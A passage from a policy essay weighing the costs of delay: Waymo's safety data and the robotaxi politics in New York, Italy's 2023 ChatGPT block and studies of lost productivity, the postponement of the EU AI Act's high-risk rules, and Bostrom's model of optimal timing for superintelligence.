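| Injury to a cyclist | 82% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

The figure for serious injuries is based on only a few crashes. On its own safety page, Waymo extended the comparison to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported roughly 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80 per cent fewer with any injury.

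Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. In a 2024 study, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo faced two claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers, and nine for property damage, compared with 78.

The newest comparison comes from a team at Hunter College led by Sam Schwartz, a sceptic and former New York traffic commissioner. In July 2026 the team reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, but it retracted the report after Waymo pointed out significant flaws. The revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62 per cent fewer injury crashes than for-hire vehicles and 87 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. For-hire drivers are a more suitable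 benchmark than all drivers, because robotaxis would replace them and because, according to Schwartz, professionals crash less per mile. However, the comparison is weakened by the fact that Waymo's driverless miles come from other cities.

None of this shows how often Waymo's cars kill people. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles, so 127 million miles of human driving would produce about 1.5 deaths. Human drivers would cover that distance without a death about 22 per cent of the time by chance. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. That September a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after running into the back of a Waymo. Other people seem to have caused both crashes, and two crashes are too few to give a useful rate.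 In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that it would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving to measure a death rate close to the human one to within 20 per cent.

Most of the miles in the record come from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, so it also provides little evidence about driving in snow, which matters in Boston and Buffalo. The record doesn't apply to other companies' cars either. A Johns Hopkins analysis that Jefferson cites found the industry's safety data limited and inconsistent.

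### RAND's case against waiting

Kalra and David Groves, of the research institute RAND, made the best-known argument for early deployment in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They asked whether regulators should allow self-driving cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver or wait until the cars are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They modelled 500 possible futures, which differed in how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Early deployment saved more lives in almost all of them, and over several decades waiting often led to hundreds of thousands more deaths.

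A simplified version explains why. The lives saved in a year are

lives saved = N × s × r

where N is the number of road deaths without self-driving cars, s is the cars' share of all miles and r is how much safer they are. Suppose N is 40,000, s grows by one percentage point a year after launch, and r rises steadily from 10 per cent in year 1 to 90 per cent in year 11, whether or not the cars are on sale. Launching in year 1 saves about 12,800 lives in the first ten years. In year 11 the cars save 3,960 lives, because they already drive 11 per cent of all miles. If regulators wait for the 90 per cent standard and launch in year 11, the cars save only 360 lives that year. Most of the loss comes from starting to build up the fleet ten years late.

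In 2017 RAND worried about cars that were barely better than human drivers, but Waymo's now seem to be much better, so waiting for a safer Waymo would gain little. Adoption, however, has been far slower than in RAND's model, which assumed that the cars would be on general sale from about 2020. Even if each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides involved ten miles of driving, the total would be 260 million miles a year, less than 0.01 per cent of what Americans drive.

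The argument for early launch also relies on adoption continuing. If a bad crash leads to a ban, the public loses the later years, when most of the lives would be saved. The risk of a ban depends on how a company behaves after a crash as well as on how safely its cars drive. RAND compared early launch with waiting for better technology, whereas New York and Massachusetts held back mainly because of jobs.

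### What one city would gain

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that New York City has 100,000 taxis and other for-hire cars, that they are in 10,000 injury crashes a year, and that each robotaxi replaces the miles driven by one of these cars. With the Hunter team's 62 per cent reduction, robotaxis would prevent 10,000 × s × 0.62 injury crashes a year, where s is now the robotaxis' share of for-hire miles.

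| Robotaxis | Share of for-hire miles | Injury crashes avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (Waymo's test fleet) | 0.008% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 62 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 620 |

At the same rates, 100 cars in Hochul's one-year upstate pilot would have prevented about six injury crashes, which is the B × D term in the net-cost formula for the plan she withdrew. Any larger loss would come from delaying the bigger fleet that a successful pilot could have led to.

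The benefit shrinks if robotaxis attract people who would have taken the subway. Suppose half of the miles driven by the 10,000 robotaxis are extra traffic. They would then replace only 5 per cent of for-hire miles, preventing 500 crashes but having 380 of their own. The net benefit would fall from 620 crashes prevented to 120. If more than 62 per cent of the miles were extra, injuries would rise.

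### Drivers, taxi owners and Alphabet

Drivers, their unions and taxi owners are the incumbents who gain from delay. In the example, 10,000 robotaxis would take the work of at least 10,000 drivers, or about 16 drivers for each injury crash avoided per year. The safety benefit would recur every year, while many of the drivers would eventually find other work. But a driver with a family and a car loan may not recover quickly. Bhairavi Desai, who leads New York's Taxi Workers Alliance, told Nessen that Uber had threatened drivers' working conditions and that robotaxis threaten the existence of the job.

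New York has a particular reason to listen to taxi drivers. The city sold medallions, the licences to operate yellow cabs, and many drivers borrowed heavily to buy them. Medallions sold for around $1 million in 2014 and for a fraction of that a few years after Uber arrived. Mayor Zohran Mamdani alluded to that history when he said that taxi drivers had already had "the rug pulled out from under them", Gizmodo reported. This is a good argument for helping drivers and for a gradual rollout that gives them time to find other work. It is a weaker argument for an indefinite ban, which provides no compensation or retraining and leaves other people to suffer injuries that robotaxis could prevent. Hochul's $1 million fee would not have gone far either, since it would have given 1,000 drivers only $1,000 each.

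Uber's position is mixed. It supports the Independent Drivers Guild, which fought Hochul's plan, and robotaxis compete with Uber's drivers. But in 2025 Uber began offering rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, so it could profit from robotaxis too. An Uber-backed group spent $12.7 million on lobbying in New York in the first half of 2026, according to Jefferson's *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (2026). The money went to a campaign about car insurance, so the figure doesn't measure opposition to Waymo.

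Alphabet is the incumbent that gains from fast deployment. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and wants to establish itself before rivals do. It spent about $1.1 million on lobbying in New York in the same six months, and it funds A Better Road Forward, a campaign group that former officials launched in September. The details of a law can also favour Waymo. A. 11500 would allow only cars that have at least two kinds of sensor able to track obstacles if the cameras fail. Waymo's cars have radar and laser sensors, but Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras. The requirement may be sensible, but it would also keep out a major competitor.

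The best argument for deploying robotaxis quickly, however, concerns passengers and pedestrians. It rests partly on the safety record. Jefferson also quotes Rodney Stanford of the American Council of the Blind of New York, who says human drivers sometimes turn away blind riders with service dogs. Upstate business groups argue that robotaxis could serve areas with little public transport.

Local governments want a say because their streets and emergency services are affected when a car stops in the wrong place. Hochul's plan required evidence of local support but let the state's motor vehicles commissioner decide what counted. In *Autonomous Vehicle Authorization* (2026), a group of organisations asked that local support mean a resolution by an elected local body. A. 11500 would instead bar local governments from adding taxes, fees or performance standards. Companies reply that different rules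 in every town would make a service unworkable. They may care more about predictable rules than lenient ones. Karl Iagnemma, who runs the robotics company Vecna, told a Massachusetts panel that firms would invest even under "somewhat burdensome" rules if those rules were clear.

### What oversight has caught

Public authorities also need crash data that a company cannot edit, as the case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, showed. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise did not show it the video of the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise's lawyers later blamed a poor internet connection for interrupting the video, but also found that employees who knew about the dragging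 had not mentioned it.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. The suspension kept a possibly dangerous fleet off the road, while Waymo kept its permits because regulators had judged the two companies separately.

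Waymo has had failures of its own. It recalled its software in February 2024 after two cars hit the same towed pickup truck, in June 2024 after one hit a telephone pole, and in May 2025 after a series of collisions with gates and chains. A software recall means updating every car, usually without taking the fleet off the road. Because the cars share software, one fault can affect thousands of them at once, but the company can also correct it much faster than anyone could retrain thousands of drivers.

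The next recall, in December 2025, was for cars that drove past stopped school buses. In Austin, cameras on the school district's buses recorded the violations, and more followed after Waymo changed its software to prevent them. Since those cars hit nobody, the violations do not appear in the crash rates. Federal investigators are also examining a case in which a Waymo struck a child near a California school.

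Malfunctions during a power cut and traffic jams on 4 July 2026 brought new scrutiny to robotaxis in San Francisco, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). The city has little power to act alone because state agencies issue the permits. In August 2023, less than two months before the Cruise crash, one of those agencies let Cruise and Waymo expand over the city's objections. City leaders now support a federal bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would set national standards to stop self-driving cars from obstructing emergency crews, according to *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026).

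## Italy's block of ChatGPT and Europe's postponed AI rules

Italy interrupted access to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which people there were already using, from 31 March to 28 April 2023. It remained available in neighbouring countries, and economists used those four weeks to measure what Italians lost. New York and Massachusetts held back a service that their residents had never had, so anyone estimating the loss there has to use figures from other cities.

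### The grounds for the block and what OpenAI changed

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, used an emergency power to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority objected above all that OpenAI had no legal basis for gathering so much personal data to train its models, according to La Voce di New York's *ChatGPT bloccato in Italia raccoglie illecitamente dati personali* (2023). It also objected that OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data and did not check users' ages. The order did not ban ChatGPT itself, but OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory records.

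Within days, OpenAI offered to cooperate, and the authority soon set its terms. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine measures, seven due by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain to users and non-users how it used personal data for training, and let them object. It had to correct false statements about people or, if that was technically impossible, delete their data. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. Returning users had to state their age. The other two, a plan for proper age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

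Before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI expanded its privacy policy and gave people a way to have inaccurate information erased, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. OpenAI also created a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Cyprus Mail's *ChatGPT is available again to users in Italy, spokesperson says* (2023) reports that the form was for users across the European Union, so people in other EU countries gained this protection without losing access to ChatGPT.

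Regulators in France, Spain and Germany opened inquiries that April without blocking ChatGPT. OpenAI might eventually have made the same changes for them, but nobody can know because it was already negotiating with Italy. The age check was weak, since a child could type in a false age. The Italian authority also lost much of its leverage once ChatGPT was back. It later accused OpenAI of never running the information campaign, which was due after service resumed.

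### A fine that did not last

In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a new six-month media campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The other charges were that OpenAI had not reported the data breach, had informed users poorly, had no age checks and had not run the earlier campaign.

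The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without ruling on any of those charges. Under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, a company with a base in the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where that base is. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Italian authority opened formal proceedings. The Italian authority argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that the authority should have passed the unfinished case to Ireland.

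*Establish, Then Escape?*, a paper by legal scholars, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns that it leaves a gap in enforcement around new products. A company could launch first, open an Irish office once a regulator objects, and have the case moved to Ireland. Any decision on the alleged violations now falls to Ireland, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The emergency order had led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within four weeks, while the ordinary procedure took three years and did not settle whether OpenAI had broken the law.

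Jeremy Bertomeu, an accounting professor who studied the block's effects, complains in Savat (2023), *A cautionary tale*, that the regulator consulted neither the people affected nor elected officials. This is a fair criticism of an order that cut off a widely used service overnight. Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini said publicly that he hoped Italians would get ChatGPT back soon, but ministers could not overrule the regulator. The regulator was still answerable to public institutions, because Italy's parliament elects its four board members and companies can challenge its orders in court.

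### What programmers lost

Most of the evidence concerns programmers, because GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, publicly records its users' activity. The studies compare the change in Italians' activity with the change among programmers in similar countries, a method called difference-in-differences. If activity in the two groups had been changing in the same way before the block, the block probably caused any divergence that began during it.

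The first study appeared before the block ended. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France, and compared the Monday and Tuesday before the block began with those just after. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, half the usual rate of 2.4 per cent. The effect was gone by Wednesday. The paper's summary describes this as a 50 per cent fall in output, but three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

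Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and looked at the four working days before and after the block began. They found no significant change in overall output, though Italians resolved fewer GitHub issues (bug reports and requests). Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block, and projects accepted more of their code. ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down with faulty answers, or distracting them.

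Over a longer period, beginners seem to have lost the most. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks: eight before the block, four during it and four after. It matched Italians with foreign users who had similar profiles and past activity. Italian output, measured by new projects and contributions of code, fell by 6.4 per cent during the block, with a margin of error from about 2 to 10 per cent, and then returned to its earlier level. The fall was 15.2 per cent among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, while the output of more experienced users did not change significantly.

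A loss of 6.4 per cent over the block's 18 or so working days is a little more than one day's work per programmer. But the weekly figures show a statistically clear drop only in the first and fourth weeks, and the fourth included Italy's holiday on 25 April, which France does not have. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days, but not for people who took extra days off around the holiday. They also credit ChatGPT with a 9.6 per cent rise in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code. However, they measured that rise by comparing the period after the block with the period before it, and sharing had not fallen significantly while ChatGPT was unavailable.

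The studies' results for beginners differ partly because they measure different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether someone did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much people did each week. The longer study is better for estimating lost work, because writing software takes weeks, but neither establishes how much beginners gained from the ChatGPT of early 2023.

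Many Italians also got round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky used other EU countries to estimate what Italians would have done without it. On the first working day, searches about virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, were 52 points higher than expected on Google's 100-point scale. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network for browsing anonymously, was about 9 per cent higher than expected over the week. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. The studies therefore measure the loss of convenient access to one product, which is smaller than the loss of all such tools.

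### What investors feared

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the share prices of 228 Italian companies with those of 228 companies from elsewhere in the EU and Britain, matched by industry, size and profitability. It classed companies in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed, because ChatGPT could help with many of their employees' tasks. During the block, the highly exposed Italian companies lost about 9 per cent of their value relative to the comparison group. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

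Four weeks without ChatGPT can't explain a loss that large. If a company's yearly profit is 5 per cent of its market value, four weeks of profit equal about 0.4 per cent of that value. Even a company that earned nothing during the block should have lost far less than 9 per cent. Investors may have expected years of stricter rules in Italy, or the prices may have reflected other news about these companies. The shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which fits either explanation.

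Small companies' share prices fell by about 7 per cent relative to those of large ones, and young companies' fell by a similar amount relative to those of old ones. Bertomeu and colleagues infer that the block protected established Italian businesses by taking a cheap tool away from their challengers. This supports the argument that delay helps incumbents, but it shows what investors expected, not which companies lost customers.

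The researchers also found that financial analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. That comparison is more convincing because news about a company reaches both groups. The abstract of the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), reported that Italian analysts used AI less and made less accurate forecasts. It did not mention the fall in share prices.

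### Why a month is a poor guide to a year

A year's delay could cost more or less than twelve times these losses. During a short block, people postpone work or borrow a friend's account. A longer block gives them time to find substitutes, which lowers the monthly loss, but it also stops companies from redesigning their work around the technology, which raises it. Beginners might fall behind their foreign colleagues, or they might learn more by solving problems themselves.

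ChatGPT was also only four months old when Italy blocked it. Today's models can finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so people would probably lose much more from a similar block now. The studies estimate the lost benefit in the net-cost formula but leave out H, the harm prevented, which includes the privacy that Italians gained.

### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have also released AI products later in the EU than elsewhere even when no regulator had ordered them to withdraw a product. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not open it in the EU until 13 July. Ireland's regulator had said in June that Google had not yet given it the privacy assessment it needed. The delay of almost four months had a clear legal cause, though Google could have shortened it by preparing the documents earlier.

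The law explains some gaps less well. Anthropic launched its Claude chatbot in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and in the EU in May 2024. Britain had kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU, so the text of the GDPR cannot explain the whole ten-month gap. Anthropic may have feared stricter enforcement in the EU or put larger English-speaking markets first.

Apple's case looks more like bargaining. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to rivals. American iPhone owners got the features in October 2024, about five months before Europeans did. The Commission had not forbidden the launch, and Europeans could use the features on Macs, whose operating system the relevant rules did not cover. Margrethe Vestager,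 then the EU's competition chief, treated Apple's announcement as an admission that the features would restrict competition. Apple had a real legal question to settle, but it was also publicly blaming a law it wanted changed.

Meta delayed AI products in Europe both at a regulator's request and by its own decision. In June 2024, after a request from the Irish regulator, it paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts and postponed its assistant, Meta AI, which reached the EU in March 2025. In July 2024 it also withheld its next models able to interpret images from the EU, citing unpredictable European regulation, but still released text models there. Two months later Meta helped organise an open letter from companies demanding clearer and faster decisions on AI training data, and the withheld models gave that campaign a visible example of what Europeans were missing.

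Users lose the same benefit whether a regulator or a company causes the delay, but only part of the loss is due to the law. The companies that blame the law for all of it are incumbents. A company's delay is more likely to be a tactic when no regulator has objected, when a lawful version already exists, and when the company is campaigning against the rule it blames.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and assisting the police. The EU had adopted the Act in 2024, and these rules were to apply from August 2026. They require providers to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

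The Commission's main reason for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply, and some member states had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without standards, each company would have had to interpret broad legal phrases for itself. The Commission also wanted to reduce paperwork, and estimated that its wider digital package would save businesses and public bodies up to €5 billion by 2029.

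The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards were ready, with a final deadline even if they weren't. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates and agreed on them in May 2026.

| Duties | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
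| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, stayed in place. The agreement also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

European industry had campaigned for a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 company leaders, including those of Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon had made a similar request, and the US government was pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules. The Commission replied that month that there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and the Commission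 proposed one two months later. The delay therefore benefited incumbents, including American technology companies and large European manufacturers, as well as many small companies that were not ready either.

Critics said people would lose protection while companies kept selling the systems. A coalition of 127 civil-society groups and trade unions called the wider package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The EU's data-protection authorities supported simpler rules but warned that postponement could weaken fundamental rights. If software wrongly rejects a job applicant in 2027, the applicant can still rely on privacy and discrimination law, but the software's maker will not yet have to meet the Act's requirements for testing and records.

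Some of that protection may never arrive, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years, although public authorities must eventually make their older systems comply. The extra sixteen months will increase the number of exempt systems.

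There was still good reason for some delay, because companies could not follow standards that did not exist, and the smallest were least able to pay lawyers to guess what those standards would require. Delaying every high-risk duty was harder to justify, since a company can keep records and test for obvious bias without a finished standard. The process was more open than Italy's emergency order because elected politicians debated the dates and changed the proposal. But the Commission had skipped the full impact assessment that normally accompanies a major law, so those politicians had little evidence of how much harm the delay would do.

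### Do compliance costs favour large firms?

Many compliance costs are fixed. If documenting and testing a system costs €200,000, a start-up with €1 million in revenue spends a fifth of its revenue on compliance, while a company with €1 billion spends 0.02 per cent. The AI Act reduces this disadvantage, but does not remove it, by giving small firms simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. The GDPR has been in force long enough for researchers to study whether such a disadvantage changes a market.

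Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found the 17 per cent rise in concentration among websites' technology vendors by repeatedly scanning more than 27,000 sites during 2018. The rise came mainly from vendors that handle personal data and from Google's and Facebook's growing relative shares. Websites' requests for consent did not explain it. A site that shares visitors' data is partly responsible for what happens to that data, so it has reason to drop obscure vendors and keep well-known ones. Large firms can therefore gain from a privacy law because customers trust them to comply, even if compliance costs them as much as it costs their rivals. Most of the effect soon faded, which suggests that some sites had overreacted to the new law.

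The change was larger for apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and find that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimate that the law reduces both app use and the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

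The missing new apps matter more than the apps that disappeared, many of which had few users. Developers can't predict which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of attempts removes some future successes. However, the estimate does not count the value of better privacy, and some of the lost apps may have been viable only because they collected data carelessly. The estimate also relies heavily on timing, because the law affected a worldwide store and left no clearly unaffected group of apps for comparison. Fewer apps do not necessarily mean that the largest developers gained market share.

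These studies support the claim that data rules can favour large firms, most clearly in online advertising. They are weaker evidence about the AI Act, whose high-risk duties depend on what a system is for and do not apply to most small developers. Postponing those duties does not by itself make them cheaper for small firms to meet. The delay helps challengers only if European institutions use the extra months to finish standards, set up shared testing facilities and simplify forms, which would lower the cost.

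## Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. If a future AI could cure both, each day of delay in building it might lead to nearly that many deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examines this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. He finds that, for people alive today, the best choice is often to launch it immediately or after a short delay, even at a high risk that it kills everyone.

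Bostrom is better known for warning about such risks. In 2003 he used a similar calculation to put safety ahead of speed.

### Why safety came first in 2003

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how much humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, humanity would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives for every second of delay.

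Despite numbers like these, Bostrom argued that people who want the most good overall should concentrate on reducing existential risk rather than on making the fastest possible progress. Existential risk is the risk of a disaster that wipes out humanity or permanently and drastically limits what it can become. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. If that future would last a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

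The argument assumes that it is good to bring more happy people into existence. On a person-affecting view, our choices matter only for how they affect particular people, which in practice means people alive now. Under this view, someone who never exists loses nothing, so extinction is bad only because of what it does to the living.

The 2003 paper also considered the person-affecting view. If nobody alive would see the benefits of advanced technology, extinction would take about 40 years from each living person, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But if the technology might let people live far longer, it matters a great deal whether they survive until it arrives. Someone with a person-affecting view would then have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. The 2026 paper quantifies that tradeoff and leaves future generations to later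 work.

### Launch now or never

The simplest version offers two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without it, L1 the number they would have if it went well, and x the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching raises expected lifespan if

(1 − x) × L1 > L0

which is the same as

x < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, because world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and half of all people are younger than about 30. For L1, he supposes that new medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At a constant risk, the average time left is one divided by the yearly risk, or about 1,400 years. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

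In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom warned that it would be highly misleading to say the model shows a 97 per cent risk to be acceptable. The model shows only that, on its stated assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level. Bostrom also writes in the paper that the analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

The result depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, L1 would be 60 and the break-even risk would fall to 33 per cent. Bostrom considers 1,400 years cautious because it ignores further gains, such as fewer accidents. But nobody has yet stopped human ageing, so the main benefit in the calculation is speculative.

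Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette, in which anyone who declines to play stays safe.

### Waiting for safer technology

A patient might postpone surgery until surgeons develop a safer method, and people could likewise delay superintelligence while researchers make it safer. Let p be the current risk that a launch kills everyone and r the rate at which safety work lowers it. People's yearly risk of death is m0 before a launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m1 after a successful one (1/1,400). It is worth waiting until

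r × p = m0 × (1 − p) − m1

The left side is the amount by which another year of safety work lowers the risk. The right side is the cost of that year. A share m0 of people die, each of whom would have had a 1 − p chance of surviving the launch, and the small m1 term credits the year of ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. Rearranging gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile:

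p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety work lowers it by 10 per cent of its current level each year, which makes r about 0.105. The threshold is then 19 per cent, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. Launching immediately would give people an expected 700 years of life. Waiting 9.4 years would give them about 910, even though a fifth of them would die before the launch.

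*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

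The longest delays are warranted when safety work proceeds at an intermediate pace. If the work is very slow, waiting gains too little to be worthwhile unless the risk is very high, and if it is fast, it is soon done.

In the 2003 calculation, reducing the risk by one percentage point justified more than 10 million years of delay. With these values, it justifies about five months if the risk is low and about ten months if it is near 50 per cent.

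The model overestimates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. It assumes a constant risk of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives the right average lifespan, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day amount to only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. If the death rate stayed there, the best delay in the example would be about 20 years instead of 9.4. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the right answer is between the two.

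### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three considerations. The first is discounting, or counting benefits for less the later they come. At 3 per cent a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of 33 and the ordinary 40 years to 18. Superintelligence then offers less than twice as much life, instead of 35 times as much, which favours waiting.

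Bostrom next supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which favours launching sooner. But even if the new life were infinitely good, waiting could still improve people's chance of getting it. If they had a 3 per cent discount rate and safety work cut the risk by 10 per cent a year, they should wait until the risk fell to about 34 per cent.

Better lives after launch also reverse the effect of discounting. If life after launch is no better than life now, people who discount the future more should wait longer, because the extra centuries matter less to them. But if it is twice as good, they should launch sooner to start enjoying it, and in the example, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7.

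The last change reflects that an extra decade means more to someone with 30 years to live than to someone with 1,390. Bostrom draws on studies in health economics to value a life of x years (after discounting and adjusting for quality) in proportion to x^0.74. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable. A person with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between death and a doubled lifespan, but would accept one that offered 2.6 times as many years.

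The changes in the table are cumulative. The delays are Bostrom's, and the other figures follow from his formulas. In the last two columns, the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Version of the model | Break-even risk, now or never | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
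| With life twice as good afterwards | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| With diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

The length of the delay varies much less across versions of the calculation than the break-even risk does. Someone who rejects the 97 per cent figure as absurd must therefore still face the argument for a fairly short wait. But in every version, people launch when the risk of extinction is at least 15 per cent.

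### Priority to the worst off

The best delay for the average person does not suit many individuals. In the simplest version of the example, people with an average of 10 years left to live should wait about four months, while those with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

Many philosophers hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later, safer one. The argument also applies to people in poor countries, who he finds have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, despite being younger.

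One objection to this conclusion is that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. Old people would then have less to gain from a launch, while young people could lose the years they were due. Bostrom accepts that this would lengthen the best delay considerably, but he thinks the idea confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

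### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom first assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety work proceeds at a steady rate. He then distinguishes the years before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety work to speed up sharply when the pause begins, because researchers could then study the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow again once they have solved the easier problems.

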